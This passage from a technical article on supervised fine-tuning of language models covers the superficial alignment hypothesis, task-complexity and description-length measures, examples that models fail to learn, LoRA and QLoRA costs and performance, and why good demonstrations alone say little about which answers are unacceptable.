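These percentages understate the change. The base model was always given the beginning of the tuned model's answer, so the comparison doesn't test whether it would have started answering the question on its own. The percentages also count every token equally, regardless of its importance. In a 100-token answer, about eight tokens would fall outside the base model's top three, and one of them could be the "cannot" that turns help into a refusal. Changing "cold" to "hot" in the advice about the shirt also changes only one token.

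Lin and colleagues then tested base models without changing their weights. They gave the models a fixed prompt containing general instructions and three carefully styled examples of questions and answers. On their test of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral's SFT model and the chat version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. To do this with three examples in the prompt, the base models must already have had most of what those answers required.

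A more recent experiment separates format from content by using examples with wrong content. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on eight three-line examples that had the right layout but wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then trained it with RL, rewarding correct answers to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The model solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions followed by the same RL, and 35.0% after RL alone.

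The eight wrong examples can't have taught the model any arithmetic, so it must have benefited from their layout. The size of the benefit is less certain, because eight examples with *correct* sums led to only 60.9%. The content did matter before RL. When the researchers put an error in every example in the full set, the average score after SFT alone fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. RL could repair this damage because it added information about which answers were right.

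### What happens with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the idea that a small dataset is enough. They fine-tuned several sizes of Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, programming, instruction-following, and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Scores kept rising with the amount of data, roughly as a power law:

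$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant that depends on the model and task. Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If $b$ were 5, the factor would be about 1.15, so a model that scored 20% with 1,000 examples would score 23% with 2,000 and about 32% with 10,000. The gains continue but become steadily more expensive. (The law has to break down eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.)

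The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling past 1,000 examples. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra concludes that a little SFT gets a model to reason in steps, and that further SFT helps, but the gains are small and the data is expensive.

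One of their comparisons used LIMA's own dataset. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions, then tested both on new GSM8K problems:

| Training data | Correct answers | Responses GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 GSM8K solutions | 46.5% | 0.24% |

Using the same judging instructions as Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the responses of the model that was usually wrong, presumably because they read more like a chatbot's. A preference test therefore can't establish that 1,000 examples are enough for mathematics. This doesn't invalidate LIMA's results on requests for advice or stories, where style is a good part of what people want.

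Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether SFT could add facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining cutoff and fine-tuned the model on one question about each, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then asked questions that required a further step, such as who that singer's father is. The base model's score on these rose from 12% to 37%. A copy they had first trained on older material to reason in steps rose from 27% to 55%. Many of the remaining errors involved invented details about the events. This second model scored 71% when the researchers put the relevant event in its prompt.

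SFT can therefore add knowledge, though not very efficiently. This refutes the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues had written that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which is compatible with a model learning a hundred news stories from SFT.

### How much information does a model need?

Part of the trouble is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "superficial" have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that can at least be estimated. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to the model:

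$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights, which don't count toward its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

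The program can be anything that adapts the model. It might contain a prompt, demonstrations with instructions to train on them, or extra weights for the network. To keep the program's text short, the researchers compress it with the model itself. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the cross-entropy loss with a base-2 logarithm. If the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.20, the word takes 2.3 bits, while a word with a probability near 1 takes almost none.

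No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers tried many programs and reported the shortest that worked. Before adaptation, their base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems.

| Model and task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (32 billion weights), GSM8K | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion weights), GSM8K | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
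| SmolLM3 (3 billion weights), GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4%, its best |

The shortest program, at 545 bytes, is about as long as a small paragraph. The 151-kilobyte program is the size of an ordinary photograph on the web, and much longer programs scored little better. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints, all three models studied needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores. For SmolLM3 on GSM8K, the figure is 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete copy of the model's weights. The true minimum is probably far lower, since the training data took up less than 4 megabytes and a program could in principle repeat the training.

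Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A small amount of information can produce most of a model's improvement in score, but the last few points can still require much more. Whether adaptation looks superficial therefore depends on the target score, and the same base model can support LIMA's claim at a lower target and its critics' claim at a higher one.

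The researchers also tested models after full post-training. For the base version of the smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, the best GSM8K score required a program of about 600 kilobytes. For the post-trained version, anything beyond about 1 kilobyte made little difference. On this account, post-training makes it easy to get performance that pretraining already made possible. Some of the effect may instead come from the post-training data for these models, which included the training sets of both GSM8K and IFEval. The researchers ran two more tasks to check for this.

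A short program doesn't mean that a developer needs only a few demonstrations. The measure ignores the cost of finding the program, and the researchers selected theirs by trying many settings and drawing on full training sets. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure that follows an actual training run:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\,\right]$$

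The sum $\sum_i (\ell_i - L_{\text{test}})$ estimates how much generally useful information the model learned from the data. Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the loss per answer falls steadily from 100 bits to 40. If the fall takes 10 examples, the model has learned about 300 bits, and if it takes 10,000, about 300,000. Random answers add almost nothing to the sum, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

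### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Donoway and colleagues want this measure so they can tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability that the base model already had but seldom showed, or teaches a new one. Test scores alone can't separate the two, because a hidden ability and a missing one both produce a low score before training. The difference matters for safety because somebody with little money and few examples may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is already present, whereas teaching it from nothing would take much more information. They develop the theory with simplified models and show that learning the format produces an early burst of absorbed information that is easy to mistake for learning the task.

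Li and Liu distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one by asking whether the base model could produce a solution within a realistic number of attempts. They don't ask whether a solution is strictly impossible, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. If a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts and fine-tuning raises this to 60 in 100, the training has elicited an ability, even though the benchmark score has risen sharply. If the base model would not have produced a solution in any realistic number of attempts, the training has created an ability. Li and Liu accept that the answer depends on how many attempts are allowed.

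By this definition, training on a model's own filtered answers starts out as elicitation, because the model had to produce those answers first. Demonstrations from experts or stronger models can go beyond elicitation. Amazon's data came largely from other models, so it could in principle have given Rufus-Air's base model solutions it would never have found on its own. Checking whether it did would require a comparison with what the base model could do in many attempts.

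Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have shown that a strong base model needs very little to begin behaving like an assistant, and that on some tasks a few hundred bytes recover most of the available performance. Critics have shown that reasoning scores keep rising long after the model has learned the format, and that SFT can teach facts that were not in the pretraining data. It is still unclear whether a model that improves at mathematics over several thousand solutions is acquiring a skill or becoming more reliable at one it already had, because scores would rise in either case.

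### Demonstrations that models fail to learn

All of this assumes that a model learns the examples it trains on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* that it often doesn't. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 families until the training loss settled, then turned every training example into a multiple-choice question, with the demonstrated response as the right option and several plausible wrong ones. They asked each question five times and counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose the right option. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

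With four options, random guessing would be right at least once in five tries about three quarters of the time. So on most of these examples the model consistently favoured a wrong option, rather than merely being unsure. The test is still indirect, because the models were trained to write the responses, not to pick them from a list, and a model might be able to do one but not the other.

Xue and colleagues identify five reasons a model may fail to learn some of the examples it is trained on. The base model may lack background knowledge that the example presupposes, or pretraining may have left it confident of something that contradicts the example. Examples in the dataset may contradict one another. Later examples may overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, and rare or complicated examples may get too little training. The researchers tested each explanation by applying a matching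 remedy. For instance, shuffling the data and repeating neglected parts reduced the overwriting, and longer training helped with the complicated cases. Most of these remedies raised accuracy by one to three percentage points.

Supplying missing background had a much larger effect. For each unfamiliar entity in the unlearned examples, the researchers gathered about 20 documents and mixed them with ordinary text. They continued pretraining the model on this mixture, then repeated the same SFT. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4% to 14.1%. Running SFT for more epochs without the extra documents barely helped.

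Raghavendra and colleagues had much less success with continued pretraining on their 100 news events. The base model reached 16% on the questions that needed a further step, less than half the score from SFT. One likely reason is that they trained on little more than the events themselves, while Xue and colleagues supplied definitions, related facts and examples of use. A model may need to be trained on a fact in many contexts before it can use it, and a single demonstration provides only one context.

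## How does LoRA cut the cost, and when does it match full fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of hardware even with only 1,000 demonstrations, because the memory required depends much more on the number of weights than on the number of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs several times as much memory as running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to avoid needing this extra memory. It freezes the model's weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix.

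### What full fine-tuning keeps in memory

To run a model, a computer has to hold its weights, usually as 16-bit numbers that take two bytes each. To train every weight, it also has to hold a gradient for each one. The AdamW optimiser then keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which it uses to set the size of each step. Training programs usually store these averages as 32-bit numbers. They also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into limited memory, adds this up to 16 bytes per weight:

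| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | For a model of 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Researchers still use this count. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses it, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives it as a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights. The count leaves out the intermediate results that the program saves while processing the text, which take more memory with larger batches and longer examples. The largest GPT-2 model had only 3 GB of weights, yet developers could not train it with standard software on a graphics processor (GPU) with 32 GB of memory.

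The optimiser's running averages and the 32-bit copy of the weights take up three quarters of the total memory. Training requires these, and the gradients, only for the weights it updates.

### Training a small correction

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in a much simpler way than the size of the matrix would suggest. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each matrix $W$ multiplies a list of numbers $x$ coming into a layer and produces another list, $h$. LoRA adds a correction to the result:

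$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $A$ is $r \times k$ and $B$ is $d \times r$. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ condenses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these into a correction to the output. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$ but is much more constrained. At rank 1, for example, every row of $BA$ is a multiple of $A$'s single row.

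Training then goes as follows:

1. The program freezes $W$.
2. It fills $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. $BA$ is then zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly like the base model.
3. It trains on the demonstrations in the ordinary way, but updates only $A$ and $B$.
4. When training is over, it can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$. The merged matrix is no larger than the original, so the model runs no more slowly.

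$A$ can't start at zero as well. If $G$ is the gradient that full fine-tuning would compute for the whole matrix, the gradients for the two small matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

If $A$ and $B$ both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never begin. When only $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes $B$ alone, and changes to $A$ start to matter as $B$ grows.

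The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by $r$ makes different ranks comparable. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each made from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. Early in training, every piece receives the same update on average, so dividing their sum by $r$ gives an average whose expected size doesn't depend on the rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) reports early learning curves so similar across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank setting.

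Merging gave LoRA an advantage over earlier adapter methods, which inserted small extra layers that the model had to run in sequence. When Hu and colleagues timed a GPT-2 model on one short input at a time, these layers made it 21% to 30% slower.

### The savings on GPT-3

GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each contains an attention block, which draws on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each token separately. The attention block has four matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, and Hu and colleagues mostly adapted two of them, known as the query and value matrices. At rank 4 the arithmetic is:

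- One full matrix has 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights.
- Its adapter has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights.
- Two adapters in each of 96 layers have 18,874,368 weights, about 0.01% of the model's 175 billion.

The savings that Hu and colleagues report vary widely:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory during training | 1.2 TB | 350 GB |
| Saved file for each task | 350 GB | 35 MB |
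| Tokens per second per GPU | 32.5 | 43.1 |

LoRA shrinks the saved file by a factor of 10,000, but it speeds up training by only a third and reduces memory only to a little under a third of what full fine-tuning needs. The remaining 350 GB is essentially the frozen model, at two bytes per weight. (At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 TB, so Hu and colleagues must have stored some of the training numbers more compactly.)

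The speed gain is small because the frozen model still has to process every token. For a matrix with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, the forward pass takes $N^2$ multiplications per token. The backward pass takes another $N^2$ to send the gradient on to earlier layers, and full fine-tuning then spends a further $N^2$ on the gradient of the weights themselves. LoRA avoids only the last of these costs, and its two small matrices add $6Nr$. Thinking Machines therefore put the ratio at

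$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

LoRA needs almost exactly two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning for GPT-3's matrices at rank 4, and 79% for a matrix 4,096 wide at rank 256. It can't save more than a third of this arithmetic, however small the adapter is.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, go further and write that LoRA adds computation during training. The adapters do add some, but by the count above, LoRA saves more than they add unless the rank exceeds a sixth of the matrix's width. Despite this saving, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that with standard software and a fixed batch size, LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning. This is probably because small matrix multiplications make poor use of a GPU. When training is spread over many GPUs, LoRA can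 still save time because the GPUs have fewer gradients to exchange.

### QLoRA

The frozen weights take up most of the memory that LoRA needs, so compressing them can reduce it further. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Fine-tuning a model of 65 billion weights had required more than 780 GB of memory. QLoRA needed less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU, and training took 24 hours.

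Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. A pretrained network's weights mostly follow a bell curve centred on zero, so evenly spaced values would use too many of the 16 on rare, large weights. Dettmers and colleagues designed a format called NormalFloat, which spaces the values so that each would represent about the same number of weights.

The program divides the weights into blocks of 64 and records a scale for each block. A 32-bit scale adds half a bit per weight, so the program also compresses the scales, reducing the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight. This saves about 3 GB for the 65-billion-weight model. When memory runs short on a long example, the program temporarily moves the optimiser's numbers to the computer's ordinary memory.

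Whenever the program uses a frozen matrix, it first converts the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits, then multiplies as usual. The gradients pass through the converted matrix to the adapters, which stay in 16 bits throughout.

For a model of 7 billion weights, the compressed base model took 5,048 MB and the adapters 26 MB. Making the adapters smaller would therefore have saved almost no memory, and the researchers had room to put them on every large matrix. They needed to, because adapters on the query and value matrices alone did not match full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model on the Alpaca data.

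To check whether compression hurt quality, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion weights, on two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average score was 53.1% with NormalFloat, 53.0% with ordinary 16-bit LoRA, and 52.2% with a standard 4-bit format. Compression therefore lowered scores little, if at all, compared with ordinary LoRA. The evidence that QLoRA matches *full* fine-tuning comes from smaller models, mostly of 3 billion weights or fewer. Biderman and colleagues cite a later study by Ivison and colleagues in which QLoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights.

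### Many adapters on one server

Small adapters also make it possible to keep many versions of a model in less storage. One hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 TB, while one copy of the base model with 100 of Hu and colleagues' adapters takes up about 354 GB.

A company that runs a single version will usually merge the adapter, since this adds no delay. If different customers use different versions, merging is awkward because a merged matrix can serve only one version at a time. The server can instead keep the frozen model and all the adapters in memory separately, run a batch of requests through the shared matrices, and add each request's correction. Widely used serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can do this, though it takes some extra computation per token.

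### Learning less and forgetting less

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning of GPT-3 on three tasks: turning questions into database queries, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and summarising chats. On the two tasks where they varied the rank, rank 1 did nearly as well as rank 64. But these tasks are narrow, and the researchers didn't expect such a low rank to work everywhere. They said retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a language the model had not been pretrained on.

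Biderman and colleagues chose harder material. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on programming and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. In each subject they used one set of demonstrations, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, and up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They tested code on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and mathematics on GSM8K. The table shows the best scores they report for rank 256, the highest they tried:

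| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code demonstrations | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics demonstrations | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | 20.3% | 29.3% |

On demonstrations, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Lower ranks fell short on code, where rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7% after four epochs. In mathematics, rank 64 came close, at 62.4%. The researchers suggest this is because word problems in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is. On raw text, even rank 256 fell behind. After 20 billion tokens of code, it scored only about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion.

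To see why, Biderman and colleagues examined how full fine-tuning on raw code had changed the weights. Capturing 90% of the variation in those changes took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA users normally choose. This casts doubt on Hu and colleagues' hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because full fine-tuning won't necessarily find a low-rank solution even where a good one exists, and the analysis didn't cover fine-tuning on demonstrations.

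The same restriction can also preserve abilities the model already had. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on code demonstrations, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on these tests and the rank-64 model averaged 50.9%. The rank-64 model had also learned less programming, so its higher score could just mean that a model that changes less forgets less. Rank 256 is better evidence, because on code it learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. In mathematics the advantage nearly disappeared. After 16 epochs, rank 256 averaged 56.7% and full fine-tuning 55.9%, and full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

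*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also finds that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when the models fit the new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, LoRA can add strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly unrelated to the pretrained ones, and models with many of these forgot *more* than fully fine-tuned models. Even ordinary LoRA substantially lowered scores on the model's earlier abilities in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025). Penalising changes that were likely to damage those abilities recovered about four percentage points, but a stronger penalty also made the model learn less, or learn more slowly.

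Biderman and colleagues also tested LoRA on Tülu-v2-mix, a general assistant dataset that contains conversations and many kinds of tasks. This dataset is closer to the usual purpose of SFT than one containing only programming problems. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on it in chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge, even at lower ranks.

### When LoRA keeps up

Thinking Machines tested when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512, tried a range of learning rates for each setting, and compared loss instead of test scores.

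At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curve. A low-rank adapter followed that curve for a while and then fell behind, and the lower its rank, the sooner this happened. Its loss still fell after that point, but each step reduced it by less than in full fine-tuning. The researchers interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity.

They suggest a rough way to estimate the capacity a dataset needs. Other researchers found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. A language model's loss on a dataset is usually around 1 bit per token, so memorising the dataset takes roughly as many bits as it has tokens. On the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, adapters on every layer have about 2.7 million weights per unit of rank, which could store about 5.5 million bits.

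By this estimate, the 685,000 response tokens in LIMA's dataset would fit in a rank-1 adapter. The 27 billion response tokens that Amazon used for Rufus-Air would need a rank of nearly 5,000 on the 8-billion-weight model, which would make the adapters larger than the model. The estimate is probably much too high for most purposes, since a model doesn't have to memorise its demonstrations to learn something general from them.

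The capacity estimate also fails to explain Biderman and colleagues' results on code. By that estimate, their 73 million tokens should have fit at around rank 13 on a model of similar size, but rank 64 was clearly too low. The two studies used different measures, and a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in how many programs work. The figure of 2 bits per weight also describes how much a network can store after very long training, not how quickly it learns. Thinking Machines acknowledge that they can't yet predict accurately when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning.

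Batch size mattered as well as capacity. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss worsened more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size increased, and a higher rank didn't help. The likely cause is that LoRA optimises a product of two matrices rather than one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer may lose little by avoiding large ones.

The choice of layers mattered more. Adapters on only the attention matrices, at rank 256, did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward matrices, at rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion weights. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones didn't help further. Dettmers and colleagues had also found attention adapters insufficient, and Biderman and colleagues had traced most of the benefit to the feed-forward blocks. These blocks contain most of a model's weights, about two thirds in GPT-3. Hu and colleagues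 left them untouched for simplicity.

Thinking Machines also tested RL on mathematics problems, where even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. They explain this by how little information this kind of RL gives the model. In one experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems and learned only whether each answer was right. This gave it at most about 320,000 bits of information, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights. A demonstration thousands of tokens long can supply about a thousand times as much information as one right-or-wrong grade, though much of it concerns the wording of that particular answer.

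### Learning rates and improved versions of LoRA

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and Biderman and colleagues also recommend a rate about ten times as high. Nobody has a good explanation for the figure, but it means that comparing the two methods at the same learning rate puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

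Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show how much this can matter. They trained small models, with 400 million weights, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and repeated most of the runs with 15 random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored two to three percentage points higher than LoRA when the models trained on the label alone. When the researchers used the same search to choose the learning rates for both methods, on one of their two network types, the gap shrank to within a margin they had set in advance.

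In the other type of network, which generates text, training the model with LoRA to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points, while training it to add a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. So the content of the training text mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA, often reporting large gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 had presented their results at a fixed learning rate. They compared nine variants with ordinary LoRA on models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights, tuning the learning rate for each method. The methods' peak scores were mostly within one or two percentage points of each other.

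One of the nine is PiSSA, which starts $A$ and $B$ from the strongest components of the original matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights on mathematics problems, with a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | Ordinary LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

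PiSSA and LoRA have almost the same best score, but testing only one learning rate could hide this. PiSSA scores about 50% higher than LoRA at the lowest of these rates and clearly lower at the highest. Lee and colleagues attribute these differences to the shape of the loss. On another model, the loss had about ten times as much curvature at PiSSA's starting point as at LoRA's. Higher curvature calls for smaller steps, and PiSSA's best learning rate on that model was about ten times lower than LoRA's.

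He and colleagues reached the same conclusion after testing 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments. Well-tuned ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of the variants, though some may still be worth using for other reasons, such as less forgetting. Lee and colleagues also mention a variant they didn't test, LoRA-One, whose developers did tune the learning rate and still reported an improvement of about 2%.

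Researchers agree less about how much rank matters. Dettmers and colleagues found that it made no difference once every layer had an adapter. Biderman and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal for code, and argue that earlier comparisons had held $\alpha$ constant. Dividing a constant $\alpha$ by a larger $r$ weakens the correction, so they recommend setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank. Thinking Machines kept $\alpha$ at 32 for every rank and still matched full fine-tuning, so $\alpha$ doesn't always have to grow with rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) proposes a rule for adjusting the learning rate when the rank changes, which would remove some of the trial and error.

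A higher rank can even do harm. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, cite a case in which raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions from 81.8% to 80.3%. They argue that the rank needed depends on the data as well as the model. Under certain assumptions, they prove that training a single adapted matrix has no bad solutions to get stuck in if

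$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \left(\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $r_\star$ is the rank of the best possible correction, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the curvature of the loss varies with direction. If $\delta$ is 0.5, a rank more than four times $r_\star$ is enough; if it is 0.6, the rank must be more than nine times $r_\star$ for the same guarantee. Better-chosen data can lower $\delta$ and so reduce the rank required. Developers can't use this result to pick a rank, since $r_\star$ is unknown before training, but it may explain why no single rank has worked best in every study.

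### The loss stays the same

LoRA changes which weights training can update, but not the SFT loss. When a LoRA model trains on the shirt demonstration, the loss still doesn't distinguish cool water from hot. The adapter may limit how far each update moves the model, but it adds no information about alternatives to the demonstrated answer.

Dettmers and colleagues trained their best chatbot, Guanaco, on OASST1, a collection of conversations in which volunteers had ranked several replies to the same message. To keep the training method the same across datasets, the researchers used only the top-ranked reply each time and trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Guanaco still became a good chatbot, but it learned nothing from the lower-ranked replies or from how much worse they were.

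The researchers could have used the rankings with LoRA because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the method doesn't depend on the training objective. The same small matrices can be trained on preference pairs or by RL, and anything the model learns about bad answers then comes from the pairs or the scores.

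## Why can good examples alone not say which answers are unacceptable?

Suppose two laundry experts agree that cold water is best for rinsing wine out of a shirt. The first thinks cool water is nearly as good and hot water is a mistake, while the second thinks hot water is passable and cool water is useless. If a developer asks each for a demonstration, both write "rinse it from the back with cold water". The two datasets are identical, so SFT produces the same model from both, and that model can't reflect the experts' disagreement. Asking the experts to compare cool water with hot would have revealed it, because they would have given opposite answers.

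### How much a demonstration leaves out

The InstructGPT contractors ranked up to nine answers to a prompt. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, and knowing only which came first leaves 40,320 possibilities. The full ranking carries 18.5 bits of information, while the top choice alone carries 3.2. A written demonstration usually carries even less information about the alternatives, because the writer never looked at any. For example, the expert who recommends cold water may not have considered hot water.

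*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,243 prompts with 2,357 accepted answers and 5,329 rejected ones. Exactly one answer was accepted for 95.8% of the prompts, and an expert wrote the accepted answer in 91% of the preference pairs. Ordinary SFT on this dataset would use only the accepted answers and discard more than two thirds of the answers that the annotators judged.

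A ranking doesn't show which answers are unacceptable either. Two people can rank cold, cool and hot water in the same order, while one would accept all three and the other only the cold water. A developer therefore also has to ask which answers people find unacceptable.

### What a training step does to the alternatives

In the earlier worked example, one training step raised the probability of "cold" from 0.20 to 0.46 and lowered that of "cool" from 0.50 to 0.31 and that of "hot" from 0.30 to 0.23. "Cool", the acceptable alternative, went from being 1.67 times as likely as "hot" to 1.36 times.

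The same thing happens to any two tokens $a$ and $b$ other than the demonstrated one. If each logit can move freely, a step of size $\eta$ changes the ratio of their probabilities as follows:

$$\log\frac{p_a^{\text{new}}}{p_b^{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b} - \eta\,(p_a - p_b)$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on whether $a$ or $b$ is good advice. The step narrows the gap between them, whichever was more likely. If the base model had favoured hot water, with 0.50 for "hot" and 0.30 for "cool", narrowing the gap would have been an improvement. Here it makes the model worse, and more training makes it worse still. After ten such steps, "cold" has reached 0.93, and "cool" is only 1.12 times as likely as "hot". The base model has nearly lost its preference for cool water, which it may well have learned from web pages about laundry.

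The step lowers the probability of "hot" from 0.30 to 0.23, so a user who asks about the shirt is less likely to get bad advice. But when the model departs from the demonstration, it now recommends hot water 42% of the time, up from 37.5%.

If training minimizes the loss on this one demonstration, "cold" has a probability of 1 and the others have a probability of 0. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) uses a similar case with three answers, in which a judge has preferred the first to the second and nobody has judged the third. Minimizing the SFT loss gives both the rejected answer and the unjudged one a probability of 0. A loss that compares the two judged answers can reach its minimum without giving the third a probability of 0.

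### Answers that resemble the demonstrated one

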